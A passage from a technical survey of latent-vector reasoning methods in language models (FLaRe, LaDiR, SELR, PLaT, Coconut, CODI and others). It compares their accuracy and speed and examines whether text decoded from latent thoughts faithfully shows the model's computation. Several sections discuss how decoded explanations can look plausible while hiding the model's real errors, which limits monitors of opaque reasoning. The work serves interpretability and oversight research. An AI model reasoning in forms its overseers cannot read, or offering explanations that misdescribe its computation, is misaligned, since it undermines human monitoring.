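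Encoding the trace again gives a cleaner target. A thought can decode to a correct solution even when it is some distance from any code, and the encoder then supplies the exact code for that solution. However, the check covers only the final number, so a trace with wrong steps and a correct final number also passes.

At the same time, the model generates a thought from fresh noise in 10 steps and answers from it, and training backpropagates the answer's error through every step, much as in LaDiR. Over all of stage 2, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1% for direct answers and from 61.3% to 62.6% for decoded answers. Ouali and colleagues then repeated stage 2, changing one part at a time.

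| Version of stage 2 | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| No answer loss | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Answer loss, but no gradient into the thought | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| No flow matching on the re-encoded traces | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| Traces with wrong answers kept | 57.1% | 60.7% |

Nearly all of the gain in direct-answer accuracy comes from the answer loss, and more than half of that gain depends on passing the gradient into the thought. The re-encoded traces add almost nothing to the accuracy of direct answers and about one percentage point to that of decoded answers. One point is 13 of the 1,319 test questions, so that gain may be chance. The decoder's check matters mainly because training on wrong solutions does harm.

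The answer loss could make the thoughts harder to read, because it rewards any vector that leads the model to the right answer, even one the decoder can't turn into sensible text. The flow-matching loss counteracts this by pulling thoughts towards codes. In FLaRe the decoded answers became slightly more accurate during stage 2, so the thoughts seem to have stayed readable. Ouali and colleagues always kept some flow matching in stage 2, so their results don't show how far thoughts would drift from the codes without it.

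*LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the answer. It starts from a simplified LaDiR that fits the whole reasoning into one block of about 64 vectors, then trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. A wrong answer can come from a bad thought or from a bad reading of a good one, so LaDi-RL samples several answers from each thought and judges the thought by their average reward. On mathematics, this beat reinforcement learning on written reasoning by 5.7 points. The paper's stated objective for this phase has no flow-matching loss, so nothing in it directly keeps the thoughts near the codes that the VAE decoder learned to read.

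### How FLaRe compares with written reasoning

On GSM8K, FLaRe's direct answers were 59.1% correct. The same model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 62.5% when it wrote out its reasoning as equations and 35.0% when it answered at once. The comparison with written reasoning slightly favours FLaRe, because it trained on the extra solutions and questions and the written-reasoning model didn't. With a three-billion-parameter model, FLaRe was further behind written reasoning, at 65.2% against 72.4%.

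Ouali and colleagues also timed the methods on a single graphics card, one question at a time. These are the median times per question, with accuracy on all of GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.3% | 267 ms |
| CODI | 55.6% | 136 ms |
| FLaRe, direct answer, 1 step | 56.7% | 47 ms |
| FLaRe, direct answer, 2 steps | 57.4% | 68 ms |
| FLaRe, direct answer, 5 steps | 58.5% | 133 ms |
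| FLaRe, direct answer, 20 steps | 59.1% | 461 ms |
| FLaRe, decoded answer, 20 steps | 62.6% | 959 ms |

With two steps, FLaRe scored 57.4% at about a quarter of the latency of written reasoning. Ouali and colleagues describe that score as 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning, using the written-reasoning model in the table, which scored 59.3%, as the baseline. It would be 92% of the accuracy of their stronger written-reasoning model, which scored 62.5%.

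The best accuracy and the best speed come from different settings. With 20 steps, FLaRe is slower than written reasoning. One step takes 22 ms and one token of written reasoning takes 9.7 ms, so 20 steps take as long as about 45 tokens, while the equations for a GSM8K problem are only about 24 tokens long. FLaRe would save more time on problems with longer written solutions, if its vectors could hold those solutions.

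Decoding the thought takes another half a second, longer than the reasoning itself, and brings the total time to 3.6 times that of written reasoning. The decoding can happen after the model has answered, but a monitor meant to block harmful actions would have to wait for it. Thoughts are hardest to decode at the fastest setting, a single step, where 56.7% of direct answers were right but only 36.6% of decoded ones. The model had trained on rough one-step estimates in stage 1, while the decoder needs a more finished thought.

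### Two very different scores for LaDiR

Ouali and colleagues also built their own version of LaDiR, which scored 40.6% on GSM8K at one billion parameters. The original scored 84.8%, but the two setups differ in several ways.

| | Original LaDiR | Version by Ouali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Training data | 585,000 prose solutions, from school to competition level | About 600,000 symbolic traces for school problems |
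| One block | A sentence, in four vectors | An equation, in three vectors |
| VAE decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| LaDiR on GSM8K | 84.8% | 40.6% |
| Written reasoning on GSM8K | 84.9% | 62.5% |

The smaller model and different data also lowered the score for written reasoning by 22 points. The original LaDiR matched written reasoning on GSM8K, but the new version fell far short of it, so another 22 points of its drop remain unexplained.

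Model size probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Ouali and colleagues' version scored 39.3%, 40.6% and 41.5% at 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, while the score for written reasoning rose from 59.7% to 72.4%. Unless this trend changes between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a larger model would not have closed the gap. The symbolic traces can't be the whole explanation either, since FLaRe reached 55.3% in stage 1 with the same training data.

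That points to the implementation. LaDiR is sensitive to its settings. When Kang and colleagues left out the noise they normally add to the codes, its GSM8K score dropped from 84.2% to 68.3%. Settings that suit sentences encoded in four vectors may not suit equations encoded in three. Short equations also make LaDiR slow, because each one needs a full set of steps. Ouali and colleagues estimate that their version, which uses 20 steps for an equation of about seven tokens, takes 5.5 times as long as written reasoning. The original used 10 steps for a sentence of about 22 tokens and roughly matched the speed of written reasoning.

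## Other designs for decodable latent thoughts

LaDiR and FLaRe have to generate vectors that resemble the codes of written solutions, because their decoders were trained on those codes. Several other systems avoid this problem, most by training the decoder on vectors from the reasoning model and one by restricting the model to a fixed list of codes. Their decoders' outputs range from an unordered set of words to a paragraph of explanation.

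### A decoder without word order

*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model's reasoning process as the encoder of a VAE. The model reads the question and its earlier latent states, rather than a written step as LaDiR's encoder does, and outputs a mean and variance for the next state. It samples the state from that Gaussian and takes it as its next input. The model produces its states the same way in training and at inference, so it has no separate set of codes to imitate.

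The written step serves only to produce a training target. A program renders the step as an image of text, and a frozen image encoder from DeepSeek-OCR, a text-recognition system, turns the image into 64 vectors. A small trained network maps the average of these vectors to a target $\hat z_k$ the same size as a state. Training pulls the $k$-th state towards this target.

Wang, Liu and colleagues derive their loss from a lower bound on the log-probability of each token $r$ in the written reasoning:

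$$\log p(r \mid q, R_{<r}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z_k \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid q, z_{<k})}\left[\log p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\phi(\cdot \mid q, z_{<k}) \,\|\, p_\gamma(\cdot \mid R_{k,<r})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R_{<r}$ is all the reasoning before the token, $R_{k,<r}$ is the part of that reasoning within the same step, and $z_{<k}$ are the earlier states. The first term on the right side rewards states from which the decoder $p_\psi$ can predict the token. The KL term penalises states that stray from the target distribution, which is based on the written step. An ordinary VAE reverses these roles, with an encoder that reads the text and a target distribution that doesn't depend on it.

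In the loss they actually use, the target depends on the whole step, not just the tokens before $r$. This gives the model more guidance and avoids recomputing the KL term for every token. But the whole step includes $r$ itself, so the expression is, strictly speaking, no longer a bound on the probability of predicting $r$ from what came before.

The target distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\hat z_k$ and variance 1, so the KL term has its usual formula with $\mu - \hat z_k$ in place of $\mu$. ReGuLaR gives this term full weight, whereas LaDiR and FLaRe give theirs almost none. Full weight need not cause posterior collapse, because the target changes from step to step and a state that matches it can still carry information.

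The decoder is the language model's output layer. Applying it to a state is vocabulary projection, except that the states have been trained for it. It predicts every token of a step from the state alone, without the earlier tokens, so it gives the same probabilities at every position. For 9\*2=18, it can at best assign a probability of one fifth to each of 9, \*, 2, = and 18, if each is a single token. Even with a perfect state, the error for this step is therefore at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats per token.

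Such a decoder can recover which words occur in a step but not their order, so it can't distinguish 8-3=5 from 8-5=3. The order is lost in the derivation. Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that, given its state, a token doesn't depend on the question or on other steps. The decoder could still use earlier tokens from the same step under that assumption, but the formula omits those too.

The states may contain more than this decoder can express. Accuracy over four arithmetic datasets was 42.3% when the training target was an average of token embeddings, which ignores order, and 45.6% with the image, which preserves the layout of the step. In a chemistry task, where the images also included a drawing of the molecule, ReGuLaR used a single state and described molecules better than written reasoning did. A list of likely tokens probably couldn't convey much of the information the model got from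 the drawing.

The image target affects accuracy much more than the decoder does. Removing the token-prediction term lowered average accuracy on the four datasets from 45.6% to 41.9%, while removing the KL term lowered it to 13.1%.

On GSM8K, with Llama 3.2 1B, ReGuLaR scored 34.9% using 3.7 states on average. CoLaR, a method that merges groups of consecutive reasoning tokens into single vectors, scored 26.6%, Coconut 20.5% and CODI 13.3%. The other methods' scores look too low. Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI with a Llama model of the same size, and Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured 54.6% in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*. ReGuLaR is therefore probably well behind CODI on school arithmetic.

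Wang, Liu and colleagues also compressed each whole solution into a single state. On competition problems, this method averaged 11.9% across four models, compared with 7.8% for CoLaR, which used about 62 vectors. Such a state would decode to an unordered mixture of words from the entire solution. They publish examples of the images used to train ReGuLaR, but no text decoded from its states. At inference, the model draws one token from each state to check for a marker that ends the reasoning.

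### Codes from a fixed list

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, use a vector-quantised VAE, whose codes come from a fixed list. The encoder $f$ turns a chunk $x$ of 16 text tokens into one vector, and the program replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors $e_i$:

$$\text{code}(x) = \arg\min_{e_i} \left\| e_i - f(x) \right\|^2$$

The loss replaces the KL term with a penalty on the distance between the encoder's outputs and the vectors on the list. Each entry then becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to predict these tokens like any others. It can only pick codes that the decoder has trained on, so it can't produce one that is slightly off.

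The drawback is that a code can hold little information. Choosing one of 1,024 entries conveys 10 bits, while 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could take up to 271 bits. One code can't distinguish all 8,100 possible pairs of two-digit numbers. The decoder, a small two-layer network, therefore also receives a vector that summarises the question. This vector helps the decoder write a plausible chunk, but it makes the text weaker evidence of what the code holds, as on FLaRe's language route.

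Su and colleagues replace only the beginning of the reasoning with codes. During training, they replace a random number of tokens, up to 256, and leave the rest as text. With Llama 3.1 8B, this mixture scored 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 80.1% for written reasoning, and shortened the responses from about 210 tokens to 194. So most of the reasoning is still ordinary text. When they replaced all of it with codes, the score fell to 19.9%.

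They acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns and offer the decoder as a way to reduce them. Their experiments compare accuracy, response length and the model's attention to words in the question. None of these comparisons shows whether the decoded chunks describe the opening steps correctly. An inspector may most want to read those steps, because a solution's plan usually comes first.

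### Passing each thought through text

A single continuous vector can hold a sentence almost perfectly. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 as an autoencoder. It rebuilt 98.5% of unseen GSM8K reasoning steps exactly from one vector each, and all of the unseen steps from two sets of synthetic logic and planning puzzles.

Hwang and colleagues compared these vectors, which they call semantic, with contextual ones. A contextual vector encodes the question and the steps so far, and its decoder learns to generate the next step. They then froze each decoder and trained a second GPT-2 to predict a vector for each sentence in turn. The main loss is the decoder's error on the correct next sentence, so this model learns directly to produce vectors that the decoder can turn into text.

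The semantic vectors preserved sentences well but were worse for reasoning. On GSM8K the model scored 29.6% with semantic vectors and 38.3% with the better kind of contextual vector, compared with 43.4% for written reasoning. On the planning puzzles the gap was far larger, 30.8% against 80.8%. But contextual vectors are harder to interpret, because their decoder learned to work out the next step from a description of the problem so far. When it outputs an equation, it may have computed that equation itself rather than decoded it from the vector.

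The same system can also decode each vector into a sentence, encode that sentence as a new vector, and continue from there. Later steps then receive the text that a reader sees, as in written reasoning.

This detour raised the GSM8K score with semantic vectors from 29.6% to 38.9%, probably because re-encoding turns an imperfect vector into an exact code. It also made the system more robust to noise that Hwang and colleagues added to the vectors. But it saves much less computation. On the planning puzzles, purely latent reasoning used about half as much computation as written reasoning, while reasoning with the detour used only 11% less. On shorter problems, the detour may not save any computation.

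Hwang and colleagues also built a tool called SentenceLens, which applies the sentence decoder to vectors from the model's intermediate layers. In one published example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include having fun and catching fish. The sentences decoded from the final layer describe fishing as something people do for fun, but the model chooses catching fish. Some sentences from intermediate layers say that catching fish provides food, which supports the model's answer. Someone who decoded only the final layer would have missed this reason and might have expected the model to choose having fun.

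When GPT-4o graded the decoded chains, most scored above 3 out of 5, but they scored below written reasoning. Their weakest point was soundness.

### Decoders outside the reasoning loop

Wang, Peng and colleagues built PLaT, in which a language model called the planner produces a sequence of vectors from the question, feeding each one back as its next input. A second language model, the decoder, receives one vector at a time, without the question or any earlier text, and writes up to eight tokens from each. PLaT has no text encoder. Training adjusts both models together to reproduce the written solution, including the answer.

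PLaT therefore has no separate direct answer that could disagree with the decoded one. The decoder writes the reasoning and then the answer, each piece from its own vector. This doesn't make the answer depend on the written steps, because the planner never receives the decoded text. Changing 9\*2=18 to 9\*2=20 in the output would leave the vectors behind the answer the same.

One vector can also decode to several texts, because the decoder samples its tokens. The planner always gives the same vectors for a question. Wang, Peng and colleagues drew ten texts from each vector on the GSM8K test questions. On average, 4.6 of the ten were different, and another language model judged 4.3 of those compatible with the reference solution. In one published case, the same vector gave the answer −10 when the decoder chose its most likely tokens and 10, the correct answer, in a random sample. Decoding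 such a vector once shows only one of these texts. The variety doesn't necessarily mean that the planner holds several solution strategies at once, and Wang, Peng and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The variety helps when a system can check many candidates. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT's first sample was correct on 36.2% of GSM8K questions, compared with 54.6% for CODI and 50.0% for written reasoning. With 128 samples, at least one was correct on 80.6% of questions for PLaT, 72.4% for CODI and 93.2% for written reasoning. On competition problems, PLaT's first sample was correct 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for written reasoning.

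Giving PLaT's decoder more information didn't clearly help. Access to earlier vectors raised first-sample accuracy to 38.5%, but adding the question lowered it to 31.6%. Keeping the question from PLaT's decoder therefore makes the text better evidence of the latent reasoning and doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. Wang, Peng and colleagues still say their decoder's value for auditing is unverified, because fluent text can be wrong or misdescribe the computation behind an answer.

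*CoLT* (Hu, Qin et al., 2026) uses a separate decoder only to help train models that answer questions about images. The decoder learns to write the next reasoning step from the current latent thought, and its error also trains the reasoning model. A second loss compares the thought with the decoder's hidden state after the decoder reads the written reasoning. As the paper defines this loss, its gradient reaches only the decoder, so it can affect the thoughts only indirectly. *CoLT* discards the decoder after training to save time. If the decoder were kept, its text would describe the step after the one the latent thought represents.

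### A model that decodes its own thoughts

A separate decoder adds parameters and may produce an account that doesn't match the model's reasoning. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with SELR, in which the same model reasons and explains its reasoning. It reasons as Coconut does, by taking its last hidden state as its next input, and then answers. For an explanation, the user runs the model again on the latent thoughts, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. This second run doesn't include the question or the image, so the explanation's content has to come from the thoughts or from the model's general tendencies.

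The loss adds the model's error on the answer to its error on the written reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid q, z_{1:n}) - \frac{1}{|R|}\log p(R \mid \text{instruction}, z_{1:n})$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $R$ is the written reasoning, $z_{1:n}$ are the latent thoughts, and $|a|$ and $|R|$ are lengths in tokens. For mathematics, training has two stages. In the first, the model produces one thought per written step and learns to decode a single step from its own thought. Each step is twice as likely to be chosen for decoding as the one before it. In the second stage, the model always produces six thoughts and decodes the whole solution from all of them together, so a particular thought no longer has to correspond to a particular equation.

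Zhao and colleagues compare SELR with Heima, an earlier system for answering questions about images. Heima compresses a question summary, an image caption and the reasoning into one special token each. It trains a separate language model to decode each token, so reading a complete thought takes three decoders in addition to the reasoning model.

The designs differ as follows.

| System | What one latent unit stands for | What decodes it | What text comes out |
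|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuLaR | One step | The model's output layer | Likely words, in no order |
| Token Assorted | 16 tokens | A two-layer network that also receives the question | A chunk of text |
| Sentence embeddings | One sentence, or the context before it | A frozen GPT-2 | One sentence |
| PLaT | Eight tokens | A second language model | A fragment of the reasoning or answer |
| CoLT | One step | A smaller language model, discarded after training | The following step |
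| Heima | The summary, caption or reasoning | A separate language model for each | A passage of prose |
| SELR, mathematics | A share of the whole solution | The reasoning model | All the equations |
| SELR, images | The summary, caption or reasoning | The reasoning model | A passage of prose |

With Llama 3.2 1B, SELR scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and a best published score of 40.1% for CoLaR. Written reasoning scored 64.1%. Learning to decode seems to help the model reason, since SELR's score fell to 38.0% when Zhao and colleagues removed the decoding loss from the first stage.

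On six sets of questions about images, the simplest version of SELR averaged 63.7%, compared with 62.9% for the unmodified three-billion-parameter model and 60.9% for Heima. SELR used about 16 tokens per response, while the unmodified model used 50. On one set, SELR took 0.81 seconds per question, the unmodified model took 1.64, and a version trained to write out its reasoning took 7.05.

SELR's decoded text was closer to the reference than Heima's, although Heima's decoders were more than twice as large. GPT-4o rated similarity from 1 to 5, where 3 means the texts are somewhat related but differ notably. The best SELR version scored 4.3 on summaries, 3.3 on captions and 3.4 on reasoning, while Heima scored 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2. The difference in reasoning is small, and Heima was slightly ahead on one standard measure of word overlap. The reference is a written solution from the dataset, so a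 high score shows that the decoded text resembles a good explanation, but doesn't show that the model reasoned that way.

### Why agreement with the answer is not a causal test

Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured consistency by having GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agreed with the model's own answer on held-out questions about images. The three versions of SELR averaged between 0.45 and 0.48 overall, between 0.49 and 0.53 when the answer was correct, and between 0.24 and 0.27 when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues take the gap between correct and wrong answers as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning.

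Such a gap would appear even if the text had no connection with the answer. Suppose two unrelated processes produce the text and the answer, and the text leads to the correct answer on half of all questions. The two would then agree half the time when the model's answer is correct, but much less often when it is wrong, because the text would have to contain the same mistake. Differences in difficulty would widen the gap, since easy questions tend to get both good explanations and correct answers.

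A faithful text should agree with the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. If a model answers 15 to the sticker problem because it subtracted the loose stickers, a faithful text would contain 18-3=15 and score high on consistency. A decoder that wrote 18+3=21 would give the correct solution and hide the error. The score of about 0.26 on wrong answers therefore counts against SELR, and these are the cases where an inspector most needs accurate text. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that the text is faithful, because the decoder can supply a plausible step that the model never took.

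Zhao and colleagues report a clear failure of their own method. The question asks how long a ship takes to return at 6 miles per hour after traveling out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM. SELR's thoughts decoded to 4-1=3, then 3\*10=30, then 30/6=5, which is correct, but the model answered 2. The decoding run didn't include the question, so the speeds and times almost certainly came from the thoughts. The model apparently didn't use the information in its vectors, though they held everything needed for the right answer.

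This also weakens the argument that a single model must explain itself faithfully because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. The two come from separate runs with different inputs, and the model can use the same vectors differently in each. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, SELR's consistency was 0.21 and Heima's was 0.17. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 25.5% improvement and credit the shared weights, but both scores are very low.

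The lay summary on the conference page for *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* says the explanations provide "a window into how the model actually reached its conclusion". Zhao and colleagues make a weaker claim in the paper's limitations section, where they write that "self-explainable" should mean that the model can decode its own thoughts, with no guarantee that the text fully reveals its reasoning. They add that the usual tests of written reasoning, which plant hints in the prompt or edit the reasoning text, have no direct counterpart for continuous vectors. Ouali and colleagues later came close to such a counterpart with an experiment that inserts the thought from one question into another.

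## What the decoded text shows

LaDiR's published examples show that decoded latent thoughts can be clear enough to check step by step. In one problem, three of Billy's customers buy one DVD each, two buy two each and three buy none. Each of the four blocks decodes to a separate sentence. The first gives 3\*1=3, and the second reads "His next 2 customers buy 2 DVDs each", followed by 2\*2=4. In the third, the last three customers buy nothing, and the fourth gives the total, which matches the model's answer. If the second block had decoded to 2\*2=5, a reader would know the mistake was in that step.

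The source of these vectors is unclear. Kang and colleagues put a hat on the symbol for generated thoughts in some of their examples, but not in this one, so the blocks may be the encoder's codes for a written solution. In that case, the example would show accurate reconstruction but not how the model solved the problem. The notation isn't reliable, though, because another example also lacks the hat even though its caption describes the blocks as generated.

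In that example, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. The model solves an equation over seven blocks and finds that she has 70 gold coins. The first block uses x for the number of silver coins, but the second decodes to a muddled sentence that gives the number of silver coins as "x + 30 gold coins". The next block has the right equation, x + (x + 30) = 110. An inspector couldn't tell from the text whether the model briefly mixed up the two kinds of coin or the decoder garbled a correct step.

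### Text decoded during denoising

LaDiR's decoder can also turn a thought into text before the thought is finished. Kang and colleagues gave the model a Countdown puzzle, in which it had to make 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25, and decoded the vectors at several points between pure noise (level 1) and the finished thought (level 0).

| Noise level | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gibberish |
| 0.8 | 43+8=51, 54-24=30, 51+30=81 |
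| 0.7 | 43+10=53, 54-25=28, 53+28=81 |
| 0.6 | 43+9=52, 54-27=27, 52+27=79 |
| 0.5 | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+28=80 |
| 0.4 | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+30=82 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+29=81 |

The first readable line already contains the plan to add, subtract and add again. The numbers stop changing later, roughly from left to right. Kang and colleagues describe this as the model correcting arithmetic errors in its earlier steps.

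Most of the slips are true equations that contain a wrong number, such as 43+8=51 in a puzzle that has no 8. Only one equation in the table is false, 54-25=28. Since the decoder can do the arithmetic itself, noise in the vectors mostly affects which numbers go into the equations.

The model's apparent corrections may only reflect decoding errors. The early vectors still contain a lot of noise, and the decoder may decode a noisy 9 as an 8 or a 10. One test would be to add the same amount of noise to the code for the correct solution and decode it. If similar errors appeared, noise alone could explain the original ones. Kang and colleagues don't report such a test.

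In a GSM8K example, the wording also stabilizes as the noise level falls. Brandon's iPhone is four times as old as Ben's, which is twice as old as Suzy's, and Suzy's is one year old. At a noise level of 0.9, the first block decodes to a sentence about Alice and Bob, and the second to one that mentions Instagram. At 0.8, the names are right and the equations are 2\*1=2 and 2\*4=8. The decoder doesn't see the question, so the correct names must come from the vectors. Alice and Bob are probably stock names that the decoder supplied when the vectors were too noisy to specify any.

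In Countdown, unlike LaDiR's other tasks, the decoded text is the model's output. Kang and colleagues switched off the direct answer, put the whole solution into one block and graded the text that the decoder wrote. It was correct on the first attempt for 76.6% of puzzles with four numbers and 38.5% of those with five. On mathematics problems, the model answers without decoding the blocks, and Kang and colleagues don't report how often the blocks decode to correct or even readable steps. They use selected examples to argue that the blocks are interpretable on these problems.

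### Counting the recovered steps

For FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues decoded the thought for each GSM8K test question into equations and checked whether the text contained every intermediate result from the reference solution, in the right order. It did for 46.0% of questions after stage 1 of training and 48.6% after stage 2.

For methods without a decoder, the researchers projected each latent vector onto the vocabulary and took the top token. One of these methods, PCCoT, resembles CODI but updates all its latent vectors together, in three passes.

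| Method | How the thought becomes text | All results in order | Correct direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 2 | VAE decoder | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | VAE decoder | 46.0% | 55.3% |
| CODI | Vocabulary projection | 38.5% | 55.6% |
| Coconut | Vocabulary projection | 19.1% | 36.0% |
| PCCoT | Vocabulary projection | 7.8% | 54.1% |

As a control, Ouali and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to a model without latent thoughts, at six pauses inserted before its answer, and the method scored 3.8%. When they replaced the reference results with random numbers, no method scored above 0.3%.

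The matching rule is stricter for FLaRe, whose text must contain each complete number, including the final answer. For the other methods, matching a number's first token is enough. Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so a vector whose top token is 120 could count as a match for 1200.

Both rules count a valid alternative route as a miss. In one GSM8K question, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The reference solution calculates 180, 60, 240 and 360, in that order. A model could instead add the percentages and take the remaining 60% of 600, which gives 360 without producing 180 or 240. Even a model that followed the reference solution but worked out the bonuses before the promotions would fail the test, because 60 would come before 180.

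The test also combines readability with accuracy, because a text fails if the model makes a mistake, even when the decoder reports that mistake perfectly. After stage 2, FLaRe's decoded answers were correct on 62.6% of questions. A text must include the correct final answer to pass, so about 78% of the texts with correct answers contained the whole reference sequence. The other 22% are a mixture of valid alternatives and faulty steps, but Ouali and colleagues don't report how many there are of each.

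Part of FLaRe's lead over CODI may therefore come from better reasoning. If CODI passed the test only on questions it answered correctly, then 69% of its correct answers came with a full set of intermediate results, which isn't far below FLaRe's 78%. PCCoT's low score is also hard to interpret, because PCCoT is nearly as accurate as CODI. Either it doesn't use most of the intermediate results, or its vectors hold them in a form that vocabulary projection can't show.

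### Reading thoughts without a trained decoder

CODI's score raises the question of whether a trained decoder is necessary. Vocabulary projection needs no extra training because it uses the model's own output layer, which has a learned vector $w_i$ for every token $i$. The score of that token for a latent vector $z$ is

$$s_i = w_i^\top \, \mathrm{norm}(z)$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer. In Coconut, $z$ is the kind of hidden state that the output layer normally reads, and CODI passes the same hidden state through a small extra network before using it as the next input.

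In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied this to CODI with 1,000 problems made from 20 templates. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and each member then recruits 2 more people, so the steps are 3+5=8, 8\*2=16 and 8+16=24. The third latent vector strongly favoured the token 8, and the fifth favoured 16. Across the templates, these two vectors held the two intermediate results, even when the model's answer was wrong.

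Cywinski and colleagues also found that the model uses these numbers. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result didn't change accuracy, but an average from problems with different results lowered it. They then hid the question's numbers by averaging the model's internal states over 50 versions of the question, and the model almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results did equally well. In this narrow setting, two numbers seem to account for most of what the latent vectors contribute, and both can be read from a list of tokens.

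Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran Coconut and CODI on ordinary test questions. Their early-stopping test had shown that the models hardly ever needed latent thoughts for logic puzzles about invented categories ("Each vumpus is a brimpus"). Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to settle on an answer.

On one of the puzzle sets, though, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, write out their reasoning or reason in vectors, depending on a control token. In these models, immediate answers were as accurate as Coconut's latent reasoning on both puzzle sets and within 0.4 points of CODI's. The advantage had apparently come from training on written solutions. Even if a decoder turned Coconut's vectors into a neat proof, the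 model could have answered just as accurately without that latent reasoning.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable steps only on GSM8K, because stopping early changed answers there. Even on GSM8K, in the models with three modes, latent reasoning scored at most 5.9 points higher than immediate answers and sometimes slightly lower. Cywinski and colleagues measured a gain of 4.9 points in a similar comparison. Stopping early may exaggerate how much a model relies on its vectors, because it makes the model answer in a way it wasn't trained to.

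### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each latent vector and searched the lists for complete solutions. One question asks how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. Coconut's first list includes 3 and 10, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth list includes 5 and 8, the fifth has 40 at the top, and the last has 70, the correct answer. The lists also contain words such as "whereas" and irrelevant numbers such as 332.

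Their search program works backwards from the answer. For each step of the reference solution, it checks that the numbers going into the step appear before the result. It ignores signs such as + and ×, which the lists rarely contain. It also accepts alternative solutions from another dataset, which brings the median to five solutions per question.

For Coconut with GPT-2, the program found the original reference solution for 54% of correct answers and an accepted solution of any kind for 65%. The second figure rose to 93% when the program could also take input numbers from the question. For Coconut with Llama and both versions of CODI, the program found an accepted solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers with numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% without them. The vectors in those three models therefore seem to hold mainly the results of steps. The rise from 54% to 65% also suggests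 that FLaRe's score would improve if Ouali and colleagues accepted alternative solutions.

With ten tokens per vector, a program might find almost any solution by chance. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each question's lists for five solutions to other questions with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, the correct solution was still in the lists in 24% to 36% of cases, but the vectors encoded an incorrect one more strongly. Finding a correct solution in the lists therefore doesn't mean that the model followed it.

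### Checking a step by changing the question

Someone inspecting the vectors usually has no reference solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a solution from the vectors. It assumes that the highest-scoring whole number for each vector is the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced that number from the question's numbers, earlier results or the previous vector's list.

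More than one calculation may produce the same number. In Carmen's problem, the 40 could come from 5×8 or from 10+30. The method tests each candidate by changing one of its numbers in the question. For example, changing Carmen's 8 sudokus to 7 should turn the 40 into 35 if the model multiplied, and leave it at 40 if the model added. The method makes three such changes for each candidate, then links the confirmed steps into a chain that ends at the answer.

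For Coconut with GPT-2, the method produced a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three changes had to give the expected number, 84% when at least two had to, and 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing chain is a warning sign, but the method works least well on the answers an inspector most needs to examine. The rate was also up to 49 points lower for Coconut with Llama than with GPT-2. These figures come from 460 questions in which every number fits into one token and no number occurs twice.

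Dilgren and Wiegreffe found these chains but don't claim that the models use them. Changing the question changes everything the model computes from it, so the test can show that a vector tracks the product of 5 and 8, but not that the answer depends on that vector.

Ouali and colleagues changed one number in each of a set of questions to alter an intermediate result. The text from FLaRe's trained decoder showed the new values for about 81% of the questions. Vocabulary projection showed them for 25% with CODI, 33% with PCCoT and 45% with Coconut. This is better evidence for FLaRe's decoder than the test on unchanged questions, because a decoder that only wrote typical solutions would not produce the new values.

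### Mapping vectors to written steps

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim that latent vectors are compressed but faithful encodings of written reasoning steps. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with up to eight billion parameters. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each written step and averaged the latent vectors that roughly corresponded to that step. They then trained a linear map to predict the hidden state from the average.

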